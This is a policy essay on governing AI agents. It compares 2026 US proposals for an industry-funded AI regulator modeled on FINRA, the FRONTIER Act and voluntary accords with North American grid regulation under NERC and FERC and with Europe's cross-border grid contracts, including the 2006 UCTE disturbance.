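An agency's main weakness is a lack of expertise. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. The US government's existing team for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has recently lost senior people, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* describes it as sidelined and under-resourced. The lack of expertise matters less for preventing cascades than for testing a new model's knowledge of biological weapons, because spending caps, retry limits and duplicate checks require software engineers and payments engineers, whom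 a government can more easily afford.

Most of the 2026 proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervision. A firm has to join FINRA to trade securities for customers. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. By contrast, NERC's standards are not binding until FERC approves them. FINRA's faster process would suit a retry limit that proved too tight and had to be changed within a week.

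Private certification rewards companies for complying instead of requiring them to. Under California's SB 813, a pending bill, a state commission would license private verifiers, and a company that passed their checks would get some protection from lawsuits. That protection is worth little to a company that nobody is likely to sue. In the earlier example, the battery retailer's safeguard cost $50,000 a year and saved the retailer $20,000 and everyone else $200,000. The lawsuit protection would have to be worth another $30,000 a year to make the safeguard worthwhile for the retailer, so the victims would need at least a 15% chance of tracing their losses to the retailer and winning in court. The hospital group's chance is probably much lower. Trace IDs and better records would raise it, but someone would first have to require them.

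Insurers could also require safeguards, such as order caps. Thomas credits cybersecurity insurers with some recent progress, mostly from making customers adopt basic practices such as installing updates promptly. But insurers rely on customers not all claiming at once. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to a faulty agent. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never gets more than 20 claims. If all the companies use one model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. Insurers limit their cover when losses could be this large. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the insurance on a single airliner.

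### The 2026 debate in Washington

Much of the debate's urgency came from two improvised government interventions. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and the companies wanted something more predictable.

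Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation, and Google's plan used the FINRA structure. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry-funded standards body supervised by the government, and told reporters it should be working by the end of the year.

Under Google's proposal, companies would submit a model for review up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling the model in the United States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy.

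Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The new regulator would be independent of the companies, take advice from the industry and report to the SEC. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but the order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

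The White House produced voluntary measures instead. It finalized a framework that asks companies to show powerful new models to the government before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Some western power companies had gone further by the late 1990s, signing contracts that made them pay fines.

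Congress has considered stricter rules in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that combines an agency with private certification. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements and license private verifiers, and the largest developers would each have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days while deciding what to do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and ten times that for defying an emergency order. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the use of private verifiers in an earlier version of the bill as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

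The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan (2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

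A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate that month to oppose letting the industry write its own rules. The coalition asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

States have moved faster, but their progress has been limited. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill requiring outside audits of large developers, while a Virginia law on independent verifiers imposes no requirements (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

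### When the industry stalls

The grid's history is most relevant to how much power the supervising agency should have over the rules. FERC can order a standard or send one back but can't edit it, whereas the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises.

Suppose a flood of retries takes down several payment services, and the supervisor wants a cap on retries. It gives the industry body 12 months to draft each proposal and takes 6 months to review it. Suppose the first two proposals set the cap too high to matter, and the third is good. With only FERC's powers, the supervisor would need three rounds of 18 months, so companies would have no binding cap for four and a half years. With the SEC's powers, it could correct the first proposal itself. Even with another 6 months to consult on the changes, the cap would be in force after two years.

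FERC mitigates this by approving weak standards while ordering improvements to them. Thomas writes that FERC can't impose consequences for an inadequate response. That is slightly too strong, because section 215 allows FERC to act against NERC for disobeying an order, though penalizing NERC would not produce a standard.

Thomas would combine the two models. The supervisor could request a rule by a legal deadline and write its own if the industry's proposal was inadequate. The industry would have a reason to draft a good rule promptly, to avoid having one imposed on it. The ride-through standard for solar and wind plants is some evidence for this, since it passed only after NERC's board started using its power to act without the voters' approval.

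The law may also require that a public regulator be able to edit a private body's rules. US courts generally require a private body that exercises government power to be subordinate to a public one. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a self-regulatory body for horse racing, largely because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the body's rules. Congress gave the commission that power the following month. An AI law modeled on section 215 would be at greater legal risk, because section 215 doesn't let the regulator edit the rules itself.

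A politically motivated supervisor could rewrite technical rules it doesn't understand, or rewrite them to favour a friendly company. Thomas suggests limiting edits to subjects listed in the law, and requiring public comment, written reasons and court review. The SEC rarely uses its power to edit rules, so the power is probably useful mostly as a threat.

Neither power helps if the supervisor doesn't use it, as when FERC left preparation for cold weather to voluntary advice after 2011. A law for AI agents could require the supervisor, within, say, 90 days of each major investigation, to order a standard for each recommendation or explain publicly why not.

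### Can an industry police itself?

In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, Macey, Welton and Wiseman doubt that industry-led regulation still suits the electricity industry, and argue for more direct government oversight. Self-regulation is easier when members have similar interests, as monopoly utilities once did. Now the owner of an old wind farm and the operator of the surrounding network want different things from the same standard, and a vote on it can become an argument about who pays. Industry-led regulation of AI agents would have this problem from the start, because developers and the businesses that use their models already disagree about who is responsible.

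Rivalry can also help with enforcement. Thomas argues that some member will always gain from seeing a rule enforced against its competitors. To limit the industry's control of the rules, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A new independent member would need the support of most industry members and most of the sitting independents. Thomas's April design gave each member firm a seat on the board, but by July the firms had to elect a smaller number of representatives.

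Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry that an industry-funded evaluator would resemble the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits private certifiers better than a single self-regulatory body, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another, whereas a power company can't switch from NERC to a more lenient body. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own verifier, and the bill's main safeguard against conflicts of interest is a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers are still independent.

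The proposed remedy goes further than requiring a majority of independent board members. AI companies could fund shared testing equipment, but only neutral sources could fund the work of deciding what "safe" means. NERC would not meet this condition, because charges on the electricity industry fund both its standards work and its enforcement.

They also object that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and that a one-time certificate does not work for systems that keep changing. This is a serious problem for a body deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A reliability standard can avoid part of it, because an auditor can count retries or try to exceed a spending cap without knowing how capable the model is. The objection still applies fully to any rule about how an agent should behave when a partner sends it bad data.

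Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, concludes that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The run-up to the 2008 crisis offers some support for this view. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest US investment banks under a programme they could join or leave voluntarily. By the time it ended the programme in September 2008, one bank had gone bankrupt, another had been rescued by a rival and a third had agreed to a sale. The SEC's chairman blamed the programme's voluntary design. This is a strong argument against relying on the White House accord, but a weaker one against a body with compulsory membership.

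A government agency doesn't guarantee that violations will be caught either. Bernard Madoff ran a vast fraud for years from a brokerage that was a member of FINRA's predecessor, and the SEC also missed it despite repeated, detailed warnings.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes nearly the opposite criticism to Steele's. It argues that self-regulation tends to become government regulation. In the 1930s an SEC chairman wanted the stock exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept its shotgun "behind the door." Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after the exchanges' own regulation proved inadequate. The more a private body can do to an unwilling company, the more supervision it needs under the Constitution. The approvals and appeals then remove the speed that justified using a private body.

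Cato would therefore split the work among several small private bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, each under the agency that knows its subject. The government would keep the power to issue fines and orders to stop. This could work for testing models, but it suits cascades poorly because they cross subjects. The battery shortage, for example, spread from retail to freight to health care. In 2003, two grid coordinators had no joint procedure for problems near their shared boundary, and dividing AI agents among several regulators would create many such boundaries.

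The constitutional point affects how a coordinator for agents could work. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. An order to disconnect a company's agents could also put it out of business. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a possible compromise, since they take effect quickly, expire on a fixed date and entitle the developer to a fast hearing. For agents, the time limits would have to be set in hours rather than days.

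### Rules for developers, cascades among users

Thomas would start with companies that maintain a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models on the market have reached that level, and the body would have perhaps a dozen members. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figure, and applies most of its duties only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Neither computing threshold would cover the battery retailer, which has never trained a model.

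The Act's definition of harm would also exclude the battery story. It covers incidents that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, and in which a model helps make a weapon, acts criminally without human oversight or escapes control. In the battery story, every agent after the first did roughly what its owner wanted. The Act would also leave rules about how companies use AI to the states, so no single regulator would see the whole chain. Even the coalition, which cites the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason to act, asks for standards and tests for advanced models in its letter to the Senate.

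A regulator concerned with cascades would have to register companies by what they do, as NERC does. Four functions seem to matter:

| Function | Example | Possible threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent operator | The battery retailer | Its agents can commit $1 million a day without a person's approval | Spending caps, retry limits, records |
| Agent host | The ordering service that 10,000 florists use | The same, added up over all its customers | Caps and duplicate checks for every customer |
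| Model or cloud provider | The company whose model many retailers rent | 50 registered companies depend on it | Notice of changes, spare capacity, status data |
| Shared service | A marketplace or payment service | Agents from 50 registered companies use it | Rate limits and circuit breakers |

The thresholds are invented, and the 2026 plans would cover only some of the companies in the third row. A company could avoid registration by lowering its agents' spending limits, but lower limits are the purpose of the standard. The regulator would have to count a company's subsidiaries together, as the FRONTIER Act does, to prevent it from avoiding registration by splitting its agents among them.

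A dollar threshold could still miss the haulier, even though its agent cancelled the hospital's delivery. If the agent books 60 loads a day at $1,500 each, it commits only $90,000 a day. NERC can register a small company that is material to reliability, and an agent regulator could do the same for companies whose agents can cancel deliveries of essential goods without anyone's approval. Most hauliers would probably add an approval step to avoid registering, and that step would have stopped the cascade before it reached the hospital.

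The body would also need a fair way to vote. Thousands of operators could outvote a dozen developers, or the developers could dominate because they know the technology best. NERC counts ballots by industry segment, such as transmission owners or large electricity users, so the most numerous group can't win on numbers alone.

#### What would it cost a small firm?

The best available guide to the cost is POWER Magazine's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 a year for a small power company. The cost for AI agents could be lower, because software can run many of the checks, or higher, because agents change so often.

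At $45,000 each, registering all 10,000 florists would cost $450 million a year, which is far too much for agents that can spend $500 a day. If only their ordering service had to register, and compliance cost it $500,000, that would be $50 per florist. The haulier is a harder case. It takes in $22.5 million a year from 60 loads a day over 250 days. At a 4% profit margin, $45,000 would be 5% of its profit, which is a good reason to let it choose an approval step instead of registering.

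Small firms would also help pay for the regulator. Thomas would charge companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the charge on to their customers. If the regulator needed $200 million a year and customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, the charge would be 0.1%, and a firm that spends $1,000 a month would pay $12 a year. For most small firms, the fee would matter much less than whether they had to register.

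## How can rules bind across borders?

A utility in Ontario has to follow largely the same reliability standards as its American neighbours, even though the US government has no power over it. Most Canadian provinces have used their own authority to make NERC's standards binding. Continental Europe started with a contract among grid operators and added binding EU law after a major disturbance. Grid operators can also refuse to connect a neighbour that doesn't meet their conditions. All three methods could work for AI agents to some extent, but no international rule yet uses any of them to stop failures from spreading between companies' agents.

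### One set of standards, many laws

In 2015, 34 active power lines crossed the US-Canada border, according to *After the Blackout* (2015), a Canadian government report by the Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference. Mexico's Baja California region is also connected to the US grid, and Mexican officials have joined the group in which the US and Canadian governments coordinate reliability policy.

Canada's provinces, not its federal government, have most of the authority over reliability. Each province decides how a NERC standard takes effect there, and some can reject or rewrite one:

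| Province | How NERC standards become binding | Maximum penalty in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Provincial law recognizes NERC as a "standards authority", and the grid operator's compliance division enforces the standards. | $1 million per occurrence |
| Alberta | The provincial grid operator adopts them. | $1 million a day |
| British Columbia | The provincial utilities commission adopts them. | $1 million a day in extreme cases |
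| Quebec | The energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, adopts them and sets a start date. | $500,000 a day |
| Prince Edward Island | The local utility accepts certain requirements in agreements with New Brunswick's utility. | None in law |

The same NERC standard can take effect at very different times in the United States and Canada. FERC ordered a physical security standard in March 2014, after an attack on a Californian substation, and approved it that November, but its approval had no legal force in Canada. In Alberta, the grid operator has to adopt such a standard first. A separate watchdog can then issue a fixed penalty for a violation or ask the Alberta Utilities Commission for a larger one. In Quebec, the Régie has to adopt the standard and then set a start date, which can take much longer. In early 2015, about 105 NERC standards were in force in the United States, while the Régie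 had adopted 43 and set start dates for only 12. According to NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Comments on Draft Outline*, only some of the provinces connected to the US grid had adopted the physical security standard by mid-2016.

When versions of a standard differ, each company follows the one in force where its equipment is, so two neighbours can both obey the law but have different duties. A later deadline for paperwork does little harm, but a difference in how shared equipment behaves is more dangerous, because a line between two companies will trip at whichever end has the lower setting.

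Ontario made reliability standards mandatory in 2002, five years before the United States. Canadians also helped write the rules, holding three of the 11 seats on NERC's board in 2015. This involvement probably made it easier for provinces to adopt standards from an organization based in another country.

The two countries have also prepared for cross-border investigations. In 2012 they agreed on principles for sharing data after an outage and then drafted a protocol for confidential records. Investigators of the 2025 Iberian blackout had no such permanent arrangement.

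### Europe's contract and the ship

Continental Europe's grid operators at first relied on peer pressure to enforce the common rules in their Operation Handbook. Their association, the Union for the Co-ordination of Transmission of Electricity (UCTE), then turned the handbook into a contract. De Francisci (2004), in *UCTE Multilateral Agreement*, explained that national laws differed and that a contract could make the handbook enforceable among all the operators.

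Under the plan, an operator that couldn't yet comply with a rule would declare this and agree on temporary safeguards with the other operators. A breach that caused no damage could put an operator on a "blackboard" for up to a year. If a breach caused damage, the case would go to a damages panel. UCTE reported that the contract took effect on 1 July 2005.

It faced a severe test 16 months later. The German operator E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off a high-voltage line over the River Ems so that a cruise ship, the Norwegian Pearl, could pass underneath. The shipyard then asked to make the passage three hours earlier, on the evening of 4 November 2006. The times below come from UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*.

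| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:00 | E.ON Netz tells the neighbouring operators about the new time, too late for them to reduce scheduled power sales to the Netherlands. |
| 21:38–21:39 | E.ON Netz switches off the line. More power flows over other lines, including one it shares with another German operator, RWE. |
| 21:41 | RWE tells E.ON Netz the safety limit for the shared line. |
| 22:08 | The current has passed that limit, and RWE asks for urgent action. |
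| 22:10:11 | E.ON Netz changes the connections in a substation, expecting the current to fall by about 80 amperes. According to later simulations, it rose by 67. |
| 22:10:13 | The shared line trips, and others follow. |
| 22:10:28 | The continental grid splits into three. |

The western part, from Portugal to Croatia, had lost about 8,900 MW of imports. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz, and operators shed about 17,000 MW of customer demand, partly because many small generators had also disconnected. More than 15 million households lost power. The north-eastern part had too much power, and wind farms that reconnected automatically made this worse. The operators rejoined all three parts within 38 minutes.

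After E.ON Netz switched off the line, its network no longer met the N-1 rule, the most basic rule in the handbook. Its staff had relied on experience instead of simulating the loss of another line. They also failed to allow for the different settings on the line shared with RWE, which would trip at 3,000 amperes at their end but at 2,100 at RWE's. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers hadn't known RWE's setting. RWE said it had supplied the figure in 2003, and it mentioned the setting again by telephone that evening.

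RWE simulated the switching and correctly found that its own network would be secure. But the handbook didn't specify how much of a neighbour's network an operator had to include in its simulation, and RWE left out possible failures inside E.ON Netz's network. An AI company could make the same mistake by testing whether it can survive losing its own supplier but not whether it can survive its biggest customer losing one.

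Europe's energy regulators disagreed with the operators about how binding the handbook was. UCTE called the 2005 agreement a "binding contractual relation". ERGEG's *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), the regulators' joint report, stated that the handbook was "not legally binding" and that only national rules were. The contract bound the operators to one another, but regulators couldn't enforce it, and the households that lost power weren't parties to it. Regulators also had no power to demand information from operators in other countries. They therefore called for binding European rules.

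### Binding law, and contracts beyond it

Those rules took more than a decade. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets minimum requirements for running the grid. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, so no national parliament has to adopt it first. It also addresses RWE's blind spot by requiring each operator to consider failures outside its own area if their effect on its network would exceed a set threshold.

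The regulation also sets out how to settle disagreements. When operators must agree on some detailed methods for the whole EU and can't reach a consensus, they vote. A proposal needs support from operators in at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If national regulators then can't agree whether to approve it, the EU's energy agency decides. No comparable body can settle a disagreement between FERC and a Canadian province.

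EU law doesn't bind operators outside the EU that share the same grid. The regulation required EU operators to try to reach agreements with them within 18 months. The resulting contract replaced the 2005 agreement in April 2019, according to ENTSO-E's *First milestone of future synchronous connection of the Baltic power system* (2019). ENTSO-E's *Synchronous Area Framework Agreement for Regional Group Continental Europe* lists seven operators from outside the EU as parties, including those of Switzerland, Serbia and Ukraine. The Swiss operator has a contractual duty to follow the EU's network codes, according to Swissgrid's *SAFA*.

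Members of a shared grid have the most leverage to demand compliance before a newcomer connects. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signed an agreement on technical conditions in 2019 and began a trial connection in February 2025. Their operators joined the continental group only in November 2025, after months of monitoring, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project*. War can shorten this process. Ukraine requested an emergency connection three days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022 and was connected within three weeks, although it had been preparing for years.

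Disciplining a neighbour is harder once it is connected. In early 2018 a dispute between Serbia and Kosovo left the continental grid short of power, and its frequency ran slightly low for weeks. ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018) put the missing energy at 113 GWh and reported that clocks timed by the grid were nearly six minutes slow. The shortage averaged only about 100 MW on a grid that serves hundreds of millions of people. ANSA's *Again delays for Europe clocks due to Serbia-Kosovo dispute* (2018) reported that the problem returned in July and that the political cause remained. ENTSO-E said sanctions were possible. Cutting off the region over slow clocks would have been hard to justify, because it would have endangered customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

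### Law, contract and disconnection for AI agents

| | Who can enforce it | Version for AI agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A regulator or court, mostly within its own territory | Conditions on selling to, or trading with, companies in that territory | Companies abroad may be out of reach |
| Contract | The companies that signed | Terms set by cloud companies, marketplaces and trading partners | Victims who didn't sign may have no claim |
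| Disconnection | Whoever controls the link | Blocking an agent or its host | The agent may find another route |

Suppose the battery retailer is in Germany, the supplier is in South Korea, and the supplier's agent runs on an American cloud service.

#### Contract

Contracts could bind all three without a treaty. The cloud company could require in its terms that every customer's agents have a spending cap, a retry limit and trace records, and suspend a customer that removed them. A marketplace could do the same, and also require sellers to put the rules in their contracts with hauliers. Protocol membership would be a weak basis for these contracts, because anyone can write software that uses MCP or A2A without signing anything.

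International arbitration would make such contracts easier to enforce, since courts in most countries recognize foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty. But the hospital group would still have no claim unless the contracts gave outsiders the right to bring one. Other governments may also dislike having a few American cloud companies act as regulators, especially if the US government could pressure those companies to suspend customers for political reasons.

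#### Law

A country can limit what foreign AI agents do by setting conditions for access to its market. South Korea can't easily punish a German retailer, but it can require Korean suppliers to reject duplicate orders and ask a person to confirm unusually large ones. The retailer's agent then faces those limits even if German law doesn't impose them. The EU's AI Act goes further and can apply to a company outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU.

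Thomas would use market access to regulate foreign AI models in the United States. Cloud hosts and resellers could offer a foreign company's closed model only if the American regulator had certified it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need to be on a registry of cleared models, and the government would pay for the tests. A company that deployed an open-weight model would have to attest that it hadn't retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote on them, which is normal in national regulation. Getting other countries to adopt the rules would be harder, though, because their governments would have had less influence over them than Canada has over NERC's standards.

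#### Disconnection

Disconnection is the least certain method. Once a grid operator disconnects the last line to a neighbour, no more power can cross. But if a supplier blocks an agent's address, the agent may return through another cloud company, an intermediary or the supplier's ordinary website. If the agent uses an open-weight model running on its owner's computers, no developer can switch it off or withdraw a faulty version. Thomas accepts that a determined user will still reach a blocked foreign model, but expects rules to cover most business use.

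An imperfect block on foreign agents may be enough to stop cascades. Suppose λ, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is 1.2, and half of those failures spread through foreign agents. A block that stops 80% of the foreign share reduces λ to 0.72, so the average cascade involves fewer than four companies instead of potentially spreading through the market. By contrast, a block meant to keep a dangerous model from a single terrorist fails if that person gets through. The calculation also assumes that failures get past the block at random, whereas an attacker would look for an open route.

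Suppliers can set low limits on orders from unidentified agents, and these limits also work equally well whether the agents run on a closed American model or an open Chinese one.

### International AI rules in December 2026

The EU has the most developed binding law on AI, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until at least December 2027. The Act regulates models and systems by their risks and uses. It sets no rule for how one company's agent should respond when another's goes wrong.

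On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure could help investigators trace a cascade across borders, if governments agreed to include failures in which no single system was clearly at fault. The compact is still a proposal, and the announcement didn't include rules for interacting agents.

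The G20 has so far taken a quite different approach to AI. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued in September in North Carolina, concentrates on productivity and industrial growth. At the previous year's summit, India called for a global compact on AI, but the United States had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control", according to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. A European-style contract between companies might be less open to that objection than a new international regulator.

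China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve agents. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, they would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign company could therefore still connect its agents to a model running in China. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. It limits who can get the technology but sets no rules for how agents behave when they trade.

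Google's proposal for mutual recognition comes closer to a working system for cross-border approval. As Thomas describes it, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals, so developers wouldn't have to repeat similar tests in every market. But a trading partner can learn little about an agent from the approval of its underlying model, since two companies can give the same model very different tools and spending limits. To help with cascades, countries would also have to recognize each other's checks of permissions, retry limits and shutdown procedures.

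Therefore, none of these measures directly addresses failures that spread between agents in different countries. The Manchester Compact's disclosure rules and mutual recognition could be extended to do so.

### Rivals with less in common

The main obstacle is that governments may want different things. Operators on one alternating-current grid share a frequency, so a large failure in one country reaches the others within seconds. But a failure among AI agents may stay mostly in one country's markets, and a rival government may see no reason to help or even welcome the damage. The harm can also take weeks to appear, which makes it easier to deny responsibility.

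Secrecy is also a problem. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons can reveal dangerous information, and Thomas notes that foreign nationals can't get the US security clearances needed to take part. Under mutual recognition, a government might have to accept a rival's approval without seeing the evidence, even though any government, including an honest one, has an incentive to be lenient with its own companies.

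Hostile governments can still cooperate on a narrow technical problem. The Baltic states kept their grids synchronized with Russia's until February 2025, almost three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, because a sudden break would have been risky for their own customers. Companies that trade across borders share a similar but weaker interest in ensuring that orders are genuine and payments go through only once.

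Reliability rules for agents could also avoid most secret material. Two governments that would never exchange results from biological-weapons tests could each require companies to reject duplicate orders and limit retries. A buyer abroad could check that a company rejects duplicates by sending the same test order twice. Outage data would be more sensitive, because an enemy could use a list of which companies depend on which model to choose targets.
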